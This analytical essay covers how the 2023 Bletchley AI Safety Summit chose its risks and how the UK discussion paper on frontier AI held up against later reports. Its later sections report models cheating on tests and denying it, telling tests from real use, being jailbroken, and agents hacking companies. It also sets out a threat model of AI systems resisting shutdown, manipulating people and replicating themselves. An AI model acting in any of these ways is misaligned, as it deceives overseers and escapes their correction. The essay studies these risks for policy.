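The other version is that large companies helped to decide which dangers governments would discuss. Clifford's answer does not address this, because a company can accept extra testing and still prefer a summit about its future models to one about its present conduct. Anderljung and colleagues warned more generally that regulators who depend on companies for expertise may come to favour them, and proposed seeking detailed input from academia and civil society before acting. The British government held its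 four official workshops after it had published the summit's scope.

### Fixed thresholds in later laws

Lawmakers have mostly preferred to count the calculations used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), and apply extra rules above a certain total. Anderljung and colleagues had discussed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which was perhaps more than anyone had used by mid-2023. They liked its simplicity. A developer can work out the total before training starts, and anyone who can afford that much computing can probably afford to comply with the rules.

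The main examples differ in where they set the line and in what else they count:

| Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" | Duties for these models began in August 2025 |
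| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning | In force since January 2026 |

The executive order that President Biden issued just before the summit dealt with narrow AI better than the summit did. As CSIS points out, it set a lower reporting threshold for biological models than for any others. For biology, at least, this turned the diagram's vague category of dangerous narrow AI into one that developers could check their models against. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

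The European law combines both approaches. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which is almost the British definition. A model that meets the computing threshold is presumed to have them. A company can argue that its model should not count, and the European Commission can change the threshold or add models that fall below it.

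Fixed thresholds also go out of date. The UK government's discussion paper cited research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halved the computing power needed for a given result each year. If that rate continued, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would need about an eighth as much in 2026 and would fall well below California's threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold automatically as models improved on standard tests. But developers also keep spending more on computing, so the number of models above any fixed threshold tends to grow.

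OpenAI never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one, and better models won't change that. Under the summit's definition, however, GPT-4 stopped counting as frontier AI once its competitors were far enough ahead.

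## Choosing misuse and loss of control as the two risks

Limiting the summit to frontier AI left open which harms it would cover, because the same frontier model might help a hacker, mislead a patient and put a translator out of work. In the scope document of 25 September, the UK government chose misuse and loss of control as the two kinds of risk the summit would concentrate on.

### From many harms to two

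The government justified this choice in only a few lines. It first defined AI safety very broadly, as preventing and reducing harms from AI, "deliberate or accidental", whether physical, psychological or economic. It then claimed that a "small set of potential harms" was most likely to arise at the frontier, or occasionally through very specific narrow systems. It concluded that a summit on frontier AI should deal with those harms, and named two categories of them, misuse and loss of control.

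Its example of misuse was a bad actor who uses new AI capabilities to carry out a biological or cyber-attack, develop dangerous technologies or interfere with critical systems. It warned that people could die as a result.

The entry for loss of control is much vaguer. It refers to risks from "advanced systems that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions", but doesn't describe what might go wrong with them. The UK government was clearer in a press release shortly before the summit, which described the danger that systems might act autonomously in ways that conflict with people's intentions or values.

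The argument also depends on the ambiguous phrase "most likely to be realised at the frontier". Officials must have meant harms that frontier models make more likely than other AI does. If they had meant the harms that frontier models cause most often, they would have started with false information, because a chatbot is far more likely to get a fact wrong than to help someone make a pathogen. The first meaning also fits the rest of the document, where the government acknowledged that misinformation, bias and job losses could come from AI "both at the frontier and not".

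That is a sensible test for a summit on frontier AI. But the government never listed the whole "small set", so readers could not see which other harms it had considered or why only two categories passed.

Clifford gave a fuller account on 8 November, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked him what definition of safety lay behind the summit. He said safety came down to two questions:

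- What can powerful AI systems do, who has access to them, and how should that access be limited?
- When a user asks a system for something, do its actions match what the user intends?

He linked the question about access to the danger of putting powerful capabilities "in the hands of arbitrary actors". He linked the question about intentions to more catastrophic risks, which might follow if people gave AI control of more and more social and economic processes.

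Clifford's questions explain the two categories better than the scope document does, because the questions point to different remedies. Governments can try to keep the most powerful capabilities away from dangerous people. If the problem is the system itself, restricting access won't fix it, and researchers have to find out how to make it behave as intended.

However, his question about users' intentions doesn't fully cover the worry he attached to it. Banks, hospitals and armies could hand their decisions to systems that did exactly what their users asked, and people might still, over time, lose the ability to run these institutions themselves or even understand how they worked.

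The official reason for the choice also changed over the autumn. In September it was that these two risks were the most likely to arise at the frontier. After the summit, in a Q&A on the UK government's website, Clifford called them the areas of "biggest potential risk for the global community". These reasons are different, because a new risk may be small and a big one, such as climate change, may have little to do with frontier AI. The phrase "global community" suggests a better argument, which is that an engineered disease or an uncontrollable system could hurt people far from the country where it originated. No government could deal with either alone, so both were natural subjects for an international meeting.

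### Bioweapons and diplomacy

Clifford described similar risks months before the scope document, and before he was appointed to the summit. In June, when he was advising Sunak on the AI taskforce, he told TalkTV that people could already use AI to create "new recipes for bio weapons" or launch large cyber-attacks, The Independent reported. He called these near-term risks and contrasted them with the existential risk of creating what would effectively be a new species, more intelligent than humans. The IET, an engineering institution, notes that Clifford later distanced himself from headlines that reported him as saying AI could kill many people within two years.

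At least one minister was still using a longer list in late September. Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, told the UN on 22 September that the main dangers of AI would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives", according to UN News' *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*. "Misadventure" presumably meant accidents. Three days later, the government published a scope document that listed only two categories and left out accidents. Alliteration may partly explain Dowden's choice of word, but accidents are a real kind of harm, and the government did not explain the omission.

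The Guardian reported on 25 September, the day the scope document came out, that fears in government about AI-assisted bioweapons had grown after talks with technology executives. It also reported that the reason for the summit's focus was partly diplomatic, because countries would find it easier to agree about non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, than about their own technology.

No government at Bletchley wanted terrorists to have biological weapons. Agreeing on how governments could use AI for spying or warfare would have been much harder, particularly with both the United States and China attending. In the scope document, the British government promised to combat misuse "by non-state actors", and its later press release used the same phrase to define the misuse that the summit would discuss. It did not mention in either text that leaving out misuse by states would make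 agreement easier.

The limit helped to get signatures, but it left out states, which are among the most capable attackers and have more money, expertise and patience than almost any criminal gang. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which the summit commissioned, found that state-sponsored actors were exploring how to use AI to survey the systems they meant to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that criminal groups and "state-associated attackers" were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. The distinction between state and non-state attackers is also hard to maintain, since a hacking group may work for a government that denies any connection with it.

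### Agreement in Beijing, Brussels and Washington

Misuse and loss of control seem to have suited officials who wanted a subject that China would discuss. Clifford told ChinaTalk that when he and colleagues visited Beijing, the list of risks people there wanted to discuss was "extremely similar" to one on an internet forum for effective altruists. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of them see preventing an AI catastrophe as one of the best ways to do so. At the Beijing Academy of AI, the British visitors heard about AI systems that could copy and improve themselves, and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

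The Chinese researchers may not have reached their list independently, so its similarity to the British one is limited evidence that British officials had identified the right risks. Clifford said he did not know how much of the similarity was causal, and his interviewer, Jordan Schneider, thought the Chinese discussion probably derived from the Western one. The Chinese researchers may have been reading the same papers and forum posts as their visitors. If so, the similarity shows that the two sides could talk to each other, which is what a diplomat needs, but adds little to the case that the risks are real. Clifford also gave no date for the visit, so it could have helped officials choose the two categories or just reassured them afterwards.

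The European Union and the United States were receptive too. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that the European Commission wanted any agreed approach to match its own AI legislation and to address misuse in cyber-attacks and loss of control of advanced systems. Clifford told MPs that the American executive order had a "very similar vocabulary or taxonomy of risks" on safety, and pointed to misuse and issues of control. He acknowledged that the order also went well beyond safety. This suggests real agreement among governments, although the British had been in close contact with Brussels and Washington before the summit.

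Milligan and Deutsch based their account partly on a 16 October draft of the summit's joint statement, which the organisers had circulated to attendees. According to the draft, the most significant risks at the frontier came from "potential intentional misuse or issues of control", and AI systems might "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control".

This wording was stronger than anything in the scope document. In September the government had said only that the summit would focus on these two categories. By mid-October it was asking other countries to agree that they were the most significant risks at the frontier, nine days before it published its own discussion papers on what the risks were. The draft also made loss of control much more concrete by describing systems that actively seek influence, but it did not mention that people might give up control voluntarily.

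A draft from the host is weaker evidence of what its guests believed than of what the host wanted. The summit held roundtables on both risks, and the UK government later reported that participants had found misuse, loss of control and potential leaps in capability "particularly pressing". A leap in capability is worrying because it could lead to either of the other two, if a model became able to help an attacker or evade its operators before anyone had prepared for it.

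### The charge that outsiders supplied the framing

Critics offered an explanation for the choice of risks before the government announced it. On 14 September, Politico published Laurie Clarke's article "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, cited the article in 2025 when it argued that concern about existential risk had often drawn public and political attention away from harm that companies were already doing.

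The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, made the most detailed version of the charge in October 2023. It blamed "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" for the summit's agenda, and listed the connections of people involved in the Frontier AI Taskforce or the summit:

- Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He had also been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
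- David Krueger, a researcher on the taskforce, had received more than $2.3 million in grants from funders associated with the movement.
- Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received $10 million from Google in three rounds of funding.
- Matt Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had two co-founders of DeepMind among its investors.

These connections show that the people advising the government had a lot in common, but not that anyone acted improperly. Academic institutes often take money from technology companies, and a government that wants to understand frontier models has to hire people who have worked on them. According to the taskforce's own description, quoted in Computer Weekly, some of its new researchers had experience at DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at research groups that concentrate on the dangers of advanced AI: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for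 Human Compatible AI and Redwood Research. The taskforce also planned to work before the summit with the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement about extinction in May.

There is also evidence that the companies wanted the summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that when the heads of the three leading laboratories met Sunak in May 2023, they argued that Britain could lead an international summit. All three authors were at GovAI, and Anderljung was a lead author of the paper that proposed regulating frontier AI. They are broadly sympathetic to the summit, so they had little reason to exaggerate the companies' part in it.

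In 2018, a House of Lords committee had suggested holding a summit on the ethical use of AI in London by the end of 2019, so the companies did not invent the idea. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, the committee thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing", and it was more interested in biased algorithms and data protection than in superintelligence. A section at the end of the British government's 2021 AI strategy proposed more work on catastrophic risks, but they only became a priority in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, two open letters about the dangers of AI and the meeting in Downing Street. The companies and researchers who were raising the alarm very probably influenced this change.

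The charge is more convincing for loss of control than for misuse. The Citizens complained about a focus on "a far-off apocalypse", but that phrase doesn't describe misuse such as a cyber-attack on a hospital. Officials had ordinary security reasons to worry about terrorists and criminals, whether or not effective altruists advised them. Outsiders still had some influence on the concern about misuse, since The Guardian linked the growing fear of bioweapons to conversations with technology executives.

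Another difficulty is that the companies and the people most worried about extinction wanted different things. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk, welcomed the summit's focus but argued that an "adequate" summit would acknowledge that continued development of frontier AI could lead to human extinction. Such a summit would also agree in principle that governments should limit further scaling (training ever larger models) and that developers should have to prove very advanced systems safe before building or deploying them. The paper called voluntary measures that failed to address extinction "insufficient". The summit produced voluntary measures and no limits on scaling. The campaigners got their subject onto the agenda but did not get their policies adopted, which suited the companies much better. This outcome also suited a government that had promised to regulate lightly,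 so it doesn't show that the companies were in charge.

Emran Mian, the senior official at DSIT, raised a different objection, telling MPs that press reports had "massively oversold" the division between civil society groups interested in present-day risks and companies interested in existential ones. The groups at the summit did not fit into a single camp, he said, and the companies did plenty of work on bias. This may be a fair description of the people who attended in November, but it does not show who influenced officials in September.

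In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, used the same funding links to make almost the opposite argument, that public distrust of AI was manufactured. According to Fortune (2025), he cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that call for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism. The Citizens had argued that talk of catastrophe helps big technology companies by distracting people from the companies' present conduct, whereas Sacks argued that it turned the public against AI. They can't both be right about whom the talk benefits, and nobody can tell from the funding whether an AI system could escape human control.

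No public document shows who wrote the two categories. The most plausible explanation is that company heads and safety researchers persuaded ministers to take loss of control seriously, that security concerns would have put misuse on the agenda anyway, and that diplomacy then narrowed the misuse category to non-state actors. The critics were right that a fairly small group had unusually good access to the government. That group's access is a reason to ask whether officials considered enough alternatives, but it doesn't show that the two risks are imaginary.

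### Harms that are hard to place

The UK government never claimed that misuse and loss of control covered every danger from AI, so criticising it for each missing harm would be unfair. But people at a summit need to know what belongs in each category, and several kinds of harm are difficult to classify.

Accidents are the most obvious example. Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model that recommends the wrong dose of a drug. This is not misuse, because nobody intends harm, and most people would not call it loss of control, because the staff can stop using the model whenever they like. It does count as loss of control under Clifford's question about intentions, since no doctor wants the wrong dose. Officials could therefore include or exclude many everyday errors depending on which definition of loss of control they used.

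In the scope document, the government put misinformation among the "wider societal risks" that it left to other forums, even though using a language model to fake news about an election is clearly misuse. Officials apparently counted only attacks that could kill people or disable critical systems as misuse, but they never said how severe an attack had to be.

Concentration of power may involve neither misuse nor loss of control. A company could dominate an economy by legally selling AI systems that work perfectly and obey their owners. If the owners then used the systems to seize political power, that would be misuse, but by then it might be too late to do much about it. People at Bletchley evidently cared about this, as Clifford told MPs that a question about "AI takers and AI makers" came up often: very few companies could afford to train the largest models, and it was unclear what that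 meant for poorer countries.

The two risks partly cover gradual social change. In the discussion paper that followed, officials listed handing decisions over to AI as one way people might lose control. But people can lose skills or stop questioning what a chatbot tells them long before they hand over any important decision, and it would be hard to say when this became loss of control.

The two categories can also overlap. A criminal might release a system designed to copy itself and resist shutdown. This would start as misuse and end as loss of control, so a government would need to keep such systems from criminals and also have a way to stop one after its release.

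### How later reports divided the risks

The International AI Safety Report is the fairest comparison, because the countries at Bletchley commissioned it and it covers much the same technology. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and the other contributors sorted risks into three categories instead of two. Malicious use is close to misuse. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intends. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society rather than directly from what a single model can do.

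This scheme handles many of the difficult cases better:

| Harm | Scope document, 2023 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| Cyber-attack by a state | Unclear, given the focus on non-state actors | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| Deliberate disinformation | Wider societal risk | Malicious use | Malicious use |
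| Wrong medical advice | Unclear | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| AI system beyond human control | Loss of control | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Biased answers | Wider societal risk | Malfunction | No section |
| Market dominated by a few companies | Not mentioned | Systemic risk | No section |
| Weaker human judgement | Unclear | No section | Systemic risk |
| Job losses | Wider societal risk | Systemic risk | Systemic risk |

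The biggest change is to loss of control, which had been half of the summit's stated focus but in the 2025 edition is one of three kinds of malfunction, alongside unreliability and bias. This grouping makes sense if all three are cases of a system not doing what people want, though with very different consequences. The experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought it would be severe enough to deserve attention.

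The 2025 edition has 13 sections on particular risks. Only three cover risks the government described in the scope document: cyber-attacks, biological and chemical attacks, and loss of control. The other ten cover topics such as privacy, copyright, the environment and the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries.

Bengio and colleagues cut the list to eight sections in 2026, and the same three remained. After what they describe as extensive consultation, they decided to concentrate on "emerging risks", which they define as risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, and cited the Bletchley Declaration in support. They stopped treating bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as separate subjects, partly because the UN now had a scientific panel that could look at broader concerns. In 2023, British officials had similarly pointed to other international forums.

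The evidence for the summit's two risks had also grown stronger by then. Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and still thought that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. But they found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could cause tests to miss dangerous capabilities.

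The 2026 edition therefore supports the government's decision to look for risks that arise at the frontier, but not its decision to stop at two. Bengio and colleagues used nearly the same test and also included unreliable systems, criminal use of fake content, manipulation, job losses and threats to human autonomy. They included autonomy because early evidence suggested that relying on AI could weaken people's critical thinking and make them too ready to trust its answers. They included jobs because general-purpose AI would probably automate a wide range of mental work, although economists disagreed about how many people would lose out. In 2023, British officials had listed "mass automation" among the risks for others to address.

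## The main discussion paper on capabilities and risks

On 25 October 2023, a month after choosing misuse and loss of control as the summit's two risks, the British government published its account of them. In the main document, a discussion paper called *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) argued that frontier AI was improving quickly, that nobody could reliably predict or test what it would be able to do, and that the possible harms called for more research.

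### Authors, reviewers and purpose

DSIT did not name the authors. It stated on the paper's web page that the paper did not represent government policy. It also thanked eight outside experts for their comments, including Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Arvind Narayanan and Sara Hooker.

DSIT asked people with a reasonable range of views on AI to review the paper. Bengio and Christiano, who also sat on the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board, took the risk of losing control seriously. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was known for challenging exaggerated claims about what AI could do. DSIT said that the reviewers had only offered comments and that the paper did not represent their views. It did not report which comments it had accepted.

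DSIT acknowledged that the paper concentrated on evidence for risks and left many risks out, and it wanted readers to treat the paper as the start of a conversation. It also called a loss of trust in AI the "overarching risk", because this could permanently deny people the technology's benefits. That choice makes sense for a government that also wanted people to use AI, though it is strange to rank a loss of trust above biological weapons or a permanent loss of human control.

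Readers can now check many of DSIT's claims against the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report and the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI), the successor to the Taskforce, published in December 2025. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents two years of AISI's tests on more than 30 advanced systems. Neither report is fully independent of the discussion paper. Bengio reviewed the paper and chairs the International AI Safety Report. AISI is part of DSIT and helps to run the secretariat of Bengio's report. However, AISI's test results come from new experiments, so they could have contradicted the 2023 paper.

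### More computing power, more data, better algorithms

DSIT began by explaining how developers make a language model. They first train it to predict the next word in millions or billions of documents, then fine-tune it to behave as they want. A model that gets very good at predicting computer code or mathematics also tends to get better at programming and solving problems.

Progress, in DSIT's account, had three main causes:

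- **Computing power.** Over the previous decade, the amount that developers used to train leading systems had risen 55-million-fold, or roughly sixfold every year. Most of this came from spending more money, and the rest from better hardware.
- **Data.** The amount of training data was growing by more than 50% a year.
- **Algorithms.** Better ones let developers get the same results with less computing power and less data.

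The first two matter because of "scaling laws", which researchers use to predict how well a model will guess the next word from the amount of computing power and data used to train it. The relationship had held over many orders of magnitude. Since several things were driving progress at once, DSIT thought a problem with any one of them was unlikely to stop it, and expected rapid improvement for several more years.

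DSIT was less sure about the period after 2030, when developers would run short of good text from the internet and a single training run could cost hundreds of billions of pounds. The calculation in its footnote is slightly off. If training GPT-4 cost $50 million and spending tripled every year for seven years, a training run would cost about $109 billion, not the $150 billion DSIT gave, and neither figure amounts to hundreds of billions of pounds. An eighth year of tripling would bring the cost to that level, so the mistake makes little difference to the argument.

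Scaling laws predict a model's average performance but not its particular abilities. DSIT, like Clifford, thought nobody could predict which new skills a bigger model would have, though it noted the dispute over apparently sudden jumps in ability. It added that people could improve a finished model cheaply by writing better prompts or connecting it to tools such as a calculator or a web browser. A test before release could therefore underestimate what the model would eventually do.

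Most of this has held up well. Bengio and colleagues found that models were still improving as developers used more computing power, and that a growing share of the gains came from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. DSIT had anticipated some of these techniques, including telling a model to reason step by step. But it expected them to need little computing power, whereas some of the largest recent gains have come from letting a model use much more of it while working on an answer. DSIT was right to worry about underestimating capabilities, since AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power during a test changes how capable an AI system appears.

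### AI agents since 2023

DSIT's description of AI agents is the most outdated part of the paper. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long sequence of actions towards a goal, with little or no human involvement. In 2023 people built agents by surrounding a language model with software called a scaffold, which prompts the model to make a plan and carry it out step by step. The most famous was AutoGPT. DSIT wrote that agents struggled with most tasks, often got stuck in loops and could not correct their own mistakes.

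DSIT nevertheless thought that developers might, in the not too distant future, build agents that did most economically valuable work better than human experts. Its evidence included surveys in which the median AI researcher gave at least a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035. But it noted that the surveys had critics, that no more than a fifth of the researchers approached had replied, and that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect such systems within twenty years.

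Agents improved quickly in AISI's tests. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of its software tasks that would take a human expert an hour or more, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. Bengio and colleagues reported similar progress by the end of 2025, when the leading systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Progress then sped up. In 2026 AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, faster than its earlier estimate of every eight months.

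DSIT had also warned that AI systems might speed up AI research, leaving less time to prepare for the risks. This has started to happen. According to AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, AI companies use agents to write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and AISI is uncertain how far or how fast this automation will go.

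### Immature tests and weak incentives

Before discussing particular harms, DSIT described conditions that could make many of them worse. The most basic is that developers set up a learning process instead of writing a model's behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software. This process produces hundreds of billions of numbers that even the developers cannot interpret. They also can't write down exactly what they want from the model, so they train it to score well on measures of what people prefer.

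An AI system can score highly without doing what its developers intended. In one experiment that DSIT cited in a footnote, researchers used human feedback to train a system to grasp a ball. It learned instead to put its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it looked as if it had grasped the ball.

All this makes testing difficult. Researchers can look inside a model, but by 2023 they had explained only a small fraction of the behaviour of models much smaller than the commercial ones. They can also give a model inputs and see what it does, but they cannot try everything that millions of users will. DSIT concluded that safety testing was "ad-hoc", without established standards or a scientific basis, and that governments had little capacity to do it.

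Governments now have more capacity, most obviously through AISI, but the tests have become harder to trust. DSIT worried mainly that testers would miss something, but testers now also have to allow for models that exploit the test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that AISI checked five leading models for cheating during cyber tests and caught all five, few of which admitted it when questioned.

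DSIT also correctly warned that users could often get round a model's refusal to help with harmful requests by rewording the prompt, a trick known as jailbreaking. AISI has since jailbroken every system it has tested, each time with a method that works across many harmful requests. But some developers have made this much harder. When AISI compared the protections against biological misuse in two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first and more than seven hours to defeat the second.

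DSIT's economic argument relies on a comparison with pollution. A company that emits carbon does not pay the full cost of the damage, so it has too little reason to stop. An AI company would likewise bear only part of the cost if its model helped someone attack a hospital. Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends longer on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. DSIT feared a "race to the bottom", and also a market in which a few very rich companies faced little competition.

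The argument is sound, but in 2023 it was mostly theoretical. DSIT supported it with economic models and news reports about the rivalry between Microsoft and Google, not measurements of how much companies spent on safety. Companies have some commercial reasons to be careful, since customers don't want a product that embarrasses them.

AISI has since compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship between the two. How much effort the developer had put into the defences seemed to matter most. If safeguards don't improve automatically as models get better, weak incentives to pay for them are a real problem. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but most measures of this kind were still voluntary.

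### A third heading: societal harms

DSIT sorted the specific risks under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Its October paper began with societal harms, including misinformation, bias and job losses, although the government had left those issues to other forums in September. It then discussed misuse and loss of control, the two risks that the summit was about.

DSIT wrote that frontier models state falsehoods with confidence, and cited a finding by Ofcom, the communications regulator, that 30% of British adults who go online were unsure whether information was true or did not think about it. It said workers in IT, finance and law seemed the most exposed to disruption, although new kinds of jobs might make up for the losses. It also explained that removing race and gender from the training data tends not to prevent bias, because a model can often infer them from names,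 locations and other details.

DSIT also described discrimination by biased models as "a kind of alignment problem", because the systems behave in ways their developers did not intend. This description makes the summit's focus harder to defend. The government had introduced loss of control by discussing systems that should be aligned with "our values and intentions", and a recruitment tool that marks down women's CVs is clearly not aligned in that sense.

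An employer can switch off a biased recruitment tool, whereas loss of control means that people can no longer correct the system. Bias and loss of control can therefore have the same cause without being equally dangerous or needing the same meeting. But DSIT's reasoning suggests that research into making models do what people intend would help with both, so a summit on alignment could have included bias without changing its subject.

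The paper was also clearer than the scope document about false information. DSIT listed mistakes and unintentionally spread misleading content under societal harms, and deliberate disinformation under misuse. A faked news story about an election, which had been hard to classify under the September scope document, was now plainly a misuse risk.

### Biology, cyber-attacks and disinformation

DSIT was concerned that a model which helps a scientist plan an experiment may also help someone trying to make a biological weapon. It cited evidence that frontier models could explain laboratory methods, suggest what had gone wrong in an experiment and, with the right equipment, direct laboratory robots. They could also make specialised biological design tools easier to use. Many of those tools were difficult to safeguard because they were freely available.

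DSIT added caveats to this. Experts disagreed about the size of the risk, existing systems still had a limited effect, and unfamiliar laboratory work remained hard for other reasons. Most importantly, the studies had not compared people using a model with people using existing tools such as web search, so nobody knew whether a model would give a terrorist more help than information that was already public.

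AISI has now made that comparison for one part of the work, writing instructions for a virology procedure. Among people without a scientific background, the odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those using frontier models as for those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are not probabilities, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. AISI also found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about why an experiment had failed.

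This is much better evidence than DSIT had in 2023, and it supports the concern, but it does not establish how likely an attack is. Writing good instructions is easier than following them, and an attacker would also need materials, equipment and time. AISI reports that novices with access to a model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, but it has published few details of those studies. Bengio and colleagues still found it difficult to judge how much material obstacles hold people back.

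DSIT was more confident about cyber-attacks. It thought frontier AI would probably make existing cyber risks significantly worse by letting attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Criminals were already using AI to write convincing scam messages and imitate trusted voices, and it saved skilled attackers time on writing malicious software. DSIT judged that this help was limited because models often gave wrong or unhelpful answers, but expected it to grow as they improved. It also thought future systems might carry out attacks on their own.

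That forecast has come true faster than the cautious wording suggested:

| When | What AISI or others reported |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | The best models complete fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks |
| 2025 | The best models complete half of those tasks, and one completes a task that usually needs ten years' experience |
| November 2025 | An AI developer reports that an attacker automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion |
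| Spring 2026 | Two models have each completed a simulated multi-step attack from start to finish |

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. That was out of date by the summer, when agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). In December the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a warning to all organisations.

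DSIT was also right not to predict who would benefit most. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker does, and Bengio and colleagues still considered the balance uncertain. The speed at which powerful models become freely available does favour attackers. In 2026 AISI estimated that recent open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. As DSIT had pointed out, people can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open model.

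The case on disinformation was weaker. DSIT argued that AI would make false content cheaper and more realistic, and might let campaigns send each person a different message. It cited an experiment in which people could tell text by GPT-3, a 2020 model, from human writing only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But it admitted that propaganda written by people was already cheap. Reducing the cost of writing may not change much if cost was never the main obstacle.

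Later research suggests that AI can persuade people, but not that it has transformed politics. AISI found that larger models are better at changing people's political opinions in conversation, and that methods that make a model more persuasive also tend to make it less accurate. However, it also found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who used internet search. That experiment did not test deliberate attempts to deceive people, and AISI acknowledges that other studies reached different conclusions. Bengio and colleagues found that people were using AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely.

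### Two routes to losing control

DSIT discussed loss of control last and described two ways it could happen. People might hand over so many important decisions to AI systems that they could not easily take back control, or the systems might act to increase their own influence and reduce human control. The first would make the second easier, because a system that already runs something important could gain more power more easily.

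People can hand over decisions to AI even if no machine is hostile and no single company makes a mistake. Organisations adopt AI because it is cheaper or works better than people, and the pressure to do so grows as the systems improve and competitors use them. Users also trust AI too much. In a Deloitte survey that DSIT cited, 43% of people who had used generative AI wrongly believed it was always factually correct. As the economy comes to depend on these systems, returning to human decisions becomes more expensive and riskier. The systems might then gradually steer society in a harmful direction. DSIT compared this with climate change, which is hard to stop even though many people can see it happening.

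Much of this is plausible, because companies have often become dependent on technology they do not fully understand. However, DSIT's examples of harmful systems already in use were recommendation algorithms that promote extremist content and medical software that gives bad advice. Most of these are narrow AI, which the summit largely excluded, and people can still switch them off. The examples show that organisations keep using flawed systems when it suits them, but not that the process becomes irreversible, which is what would distinguish loss of control from ordinary bad management.

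DSIT thought an AI system could reduce human control itself only if it was both disposed to do so and capable of succeeding when people tried to stop it.

The disposition could come from a person. A terrorist might tell a system to preserve itself at all costs, and some people believe that advanced AI is humanity's natural successor and might want to help it take over. It could also arise without anyone wanting it. DSIT's argument for this possibility has four steps:

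1. Nobody knows how to ensure that an advanced AI system has only the goals its developers intend, and researchers have seen many systems pursue unintended goals in the laboratory.
2. Less human control would help a system to achieve many of these possible goals.
3. Future systems may consistently take actions that advance their goals.
4. Such a system might therefore try to reduce human control without anyone telling it to.

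The second step can follow from almost any goal, even a harmless one, because a system has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes its task. DSIT cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for this point.

The third step is the most doubtful. The system that only appeared to grasp a ball had learned the wrong behaviour, but it was not making long-term plans or defending itself against interference. The argument applies only to systems that pursue their goals fairly consistently across many situations. DSIT wrote only that future systems "may" do this, and its evidence did not support a stronger claim.

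DSIT pointed to early signs of capability in three areas. The first was manipulation. In one study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an AI assistant that favoured one side, and were then considerably more likely to agree with that side. The second was hacking, which could give a system access to money, computers and infrastructure. The third was autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers, keeps itself running and adapts. DSIT said that no existing system could do this, although some agents could perform relevant tasks. Even a system with all these skills would have to gain control of something powerful, such as military or financial systems, before it could cause a catastrophe.

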